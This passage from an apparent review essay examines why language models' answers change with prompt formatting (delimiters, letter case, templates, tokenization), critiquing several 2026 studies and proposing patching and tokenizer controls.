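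Han and colleagues also tried to fix the failures permanently. Adding the average difference between original and variant representations corrected 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Fine-tuning a few layers did about as well. Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as the researchers had predicted, but 12.2% is far below the 71.7% that patching achieved. Patching can use the successful run on the same problem, which isn't available to a permanent repair.

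### Capitals that attract attention

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only letter case. In their main text experiments, they wrote the benchmark's correct answer in a different case from the text around it. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in capitals within lowercase text raised average attention to it by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating case, as in "wRoNg", raised attention by up to 2.77 points but lowered accuracy by as much as 2.88. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in accuracy reached almost 14 points.

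The gain from capitals is less impressive than it sounds because the capitals mark the correct answer. The loss from alternating case is more useful because the model attended more to the right words and still did worse. A change in attention after a format change therefore can't establish the third premise. Changing the case of text barely affected two models that reason at length before answering.

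Some of the effect may come from tokenization, since "wRoNg" probably splits into more tokens than "wrong". Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this explanation because they found the effect with several kinds of tokenizer. But unusual casing is likely to break words up in all of them, so their finding doesn't rule it out.

### A bound on the effect of a template

A more mathematical account comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's representations of two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in log-probability from the slope at h₀:

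log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the approximate change is at most

‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope shrank, but the bound still rose. By contrast, an image classifier mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they spread inputs with the same meaning apart.

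The distances aren't directly comparable. The image vectors were scaled to length 1, which limits the distance between any two of them to 2, so a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. A high bound also doesn't mean that the change is large. If the slope has length 0.1 and the distance is 70, the bound is 7, but the estimated change is zero when the slope is perpendicular to the displacement. A linear approximation is also doubtful over such a long distance.

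Liu and Chu also tested whether templates or questions explain more of the variation in the correct answer's logit, its raw score before the softmax. Across 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset, templates explained more in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. This is partly to be expected, because some templates end in "Answer:" while others end right after the last option, where an answer letter is a less natural continuation. Logits can also all rise by the same amount without changing any probability. Since the templates differ in wording as well as newlines, the result doesn't isolate the effect of delimiters.

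A separate comparison in the same paper comes closer to testing a format change. It used edits that inserted punctuation, duplicated or removed spaces, or changed the case of a letter. These edits usually moved the representation less than typing errors did and more than synonyms did. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of punctuation from that of spaces and capitals, and it measures how far the representation moved, not accuracy.

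In their last experiment, Liu and Chu patched one prompt's representation with the other's and measured the remaining difference in log-probability. In Qwen1.5-4B, the difference was 2.49 without the patch, 1.66 when they patched a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. They take this as evidence that the distance causes the sensitivity. However, a later patch copies more of the other prompt's finished computation, so the difference should shrink somewhat anyway. Zhang and McCoy similarly found that patches at the final token take effect in late layers. If Liu and Chu replaced only the final token's representation, as their notation suggests, the remaining 0.73 would mean that the last quarter of the network still uses information from earlier tokens that differs between the templates.

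### Interactions in 50 models

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, did vary separators, along with letter case and other details of five templates. They measured how combinations of words in a question affect the answer. Let v be the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only certain words and the rest are masked. For two words, the interaction is

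I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

"Green hand" can mean a beginner, which neither word suggests alone. This number measures what the pair adds to the separate words. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

When a new template changed the model's answer, about half of the important interactions changed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8% stayed similar. But even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% of the interactions in the examples were unstable. Most of this instability therefore has no visible effect on the answer, which makes it a poor explanation for a failure. Masking words also produces unnatural text, which may itself disturb the model.

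Qin and colleagues turned these changes into a sensitivity score for 50 models, where 0 means identical interactions and 2 is the maximum. The scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger and instruction-tuned models were generally less sensitive. Adding demonstrations to the prompt also generally reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first one reduced it most. Qin and colleagues never masked the template, so their results can't show what a colon or newline contributes. They tested separators only as part of a mixture of changes and didn't trace their effect through the layers.

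### Delimiters that merge with their neighbours

A delimiter can hurt accuracy without any rerouting of stored content. The simplest possibility is that changing a character also changes the tokens around it. Llama 3's tokenizer first cuts text into chunks by a fixed rule, then splits each chunk into tokens from its vocabulary. The rule allows a single space or symbol to join the letters after it, but not a newline. Here is how it cuts part of the film-review prompt without a space after "Answer:":

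| Delimiter after "Positive" | Chunks |
|---|---|
| Newline | "Answer", ":Positive", newline, "Review", ":" |
| Space | "Answer", ":Positive", " Review", ":" |
| "#" | "Answer", ":Positive", "#Review", ":" |

A newline delimiter is always separate from the words, but a space becomes part of the token " Review", leaving no separate token to store information. "#Review" may split after the "#" or somewhere else, depending on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Qin and colleagues note that even the word "Elements" is two tokens in Llama-2-7B and one in Qwen3-8B.

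The tokenizer may also merge the colon in a demonstration such as ":Positive" with the start of the answer. The prompt's final colon stands alone, so it would not match the earlier ones. This mismatch could lower accuracy with every delimiter, and might contribute to the low baselines that Su and colleagues obtained without a space before the answer.

One can test whether merging is responsible by skipping the tokenizer and giving the model token IDs directly, with the delimiter as one separate token and everything else identical. If accuracy then varies much less, merging was responsible. Merging probably can't explain the whole effect, because Llama 3's tokenization rule treats "?" and "!" alike, yet their scores were very different.

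### Rare formats and shifted preferences

A model may also do badly with "#" because examples were seldom separated that way in its training data. One could test this by training copies of a small model on the same text but swapping how often each delimiter separates examples. If each copy does better with the delimiter that was more common in its training data, rarity matters. Rerouting could still be how rarity hurts performance, since a model might learn to store content only at the delimiters that often separated examples in training.

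A more direct rival explanation is that a new delimiter may just push the model toward one label. The success of batch calibration suggests that such shifts are common. The patching experiment would need the same calibration, because patching in a newline from the good format might otherwise raise accuracy just by removing a bias toward one label.

### Correct answers that score as wrong

Finally, the model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring script doesn't recognize. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) points out that exact matching penalizes a correct answer that has a leading space, different capitalization or different tokenization. If the answer key is "B" and the model produces a space followed by "B", a strict script marks the answer wrong.

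Scoring answers by probability avoids generated text that a script can't read, but it can still miss the model's most likely answer. After "Answer:", a model may put most of its probability on "B" with a leading space. A script that compares only the versions without spaces would then rank four unlikely tokens, and a new delimiter could easily change their order. Researchers can control for this by adding up the probabilities of all acceptable forms of each answer and reading a sample of the generated answers by hand.

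Delimiter studies could also use a control from Mehta, who padded the prompts to a fixed number of characters and recorded each one's token count to avoid mistaking effects of length for effects of format.

The dictionary-lookup task, on which Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95%, would be a good place to run the patching experiment. It has no small set of labels that the model could be biased toward, and a correct value is easy to recognize. The patch could also be more precise, covering only the delimiter after the requested key and its value. If that patch restored the answer, and patching the delimiters after other entries did not, the delimiter would very likely be carrying the entry's content. If patches at the other delimiters helped just as much, the model had probably failed to identify where the entries begin and end.
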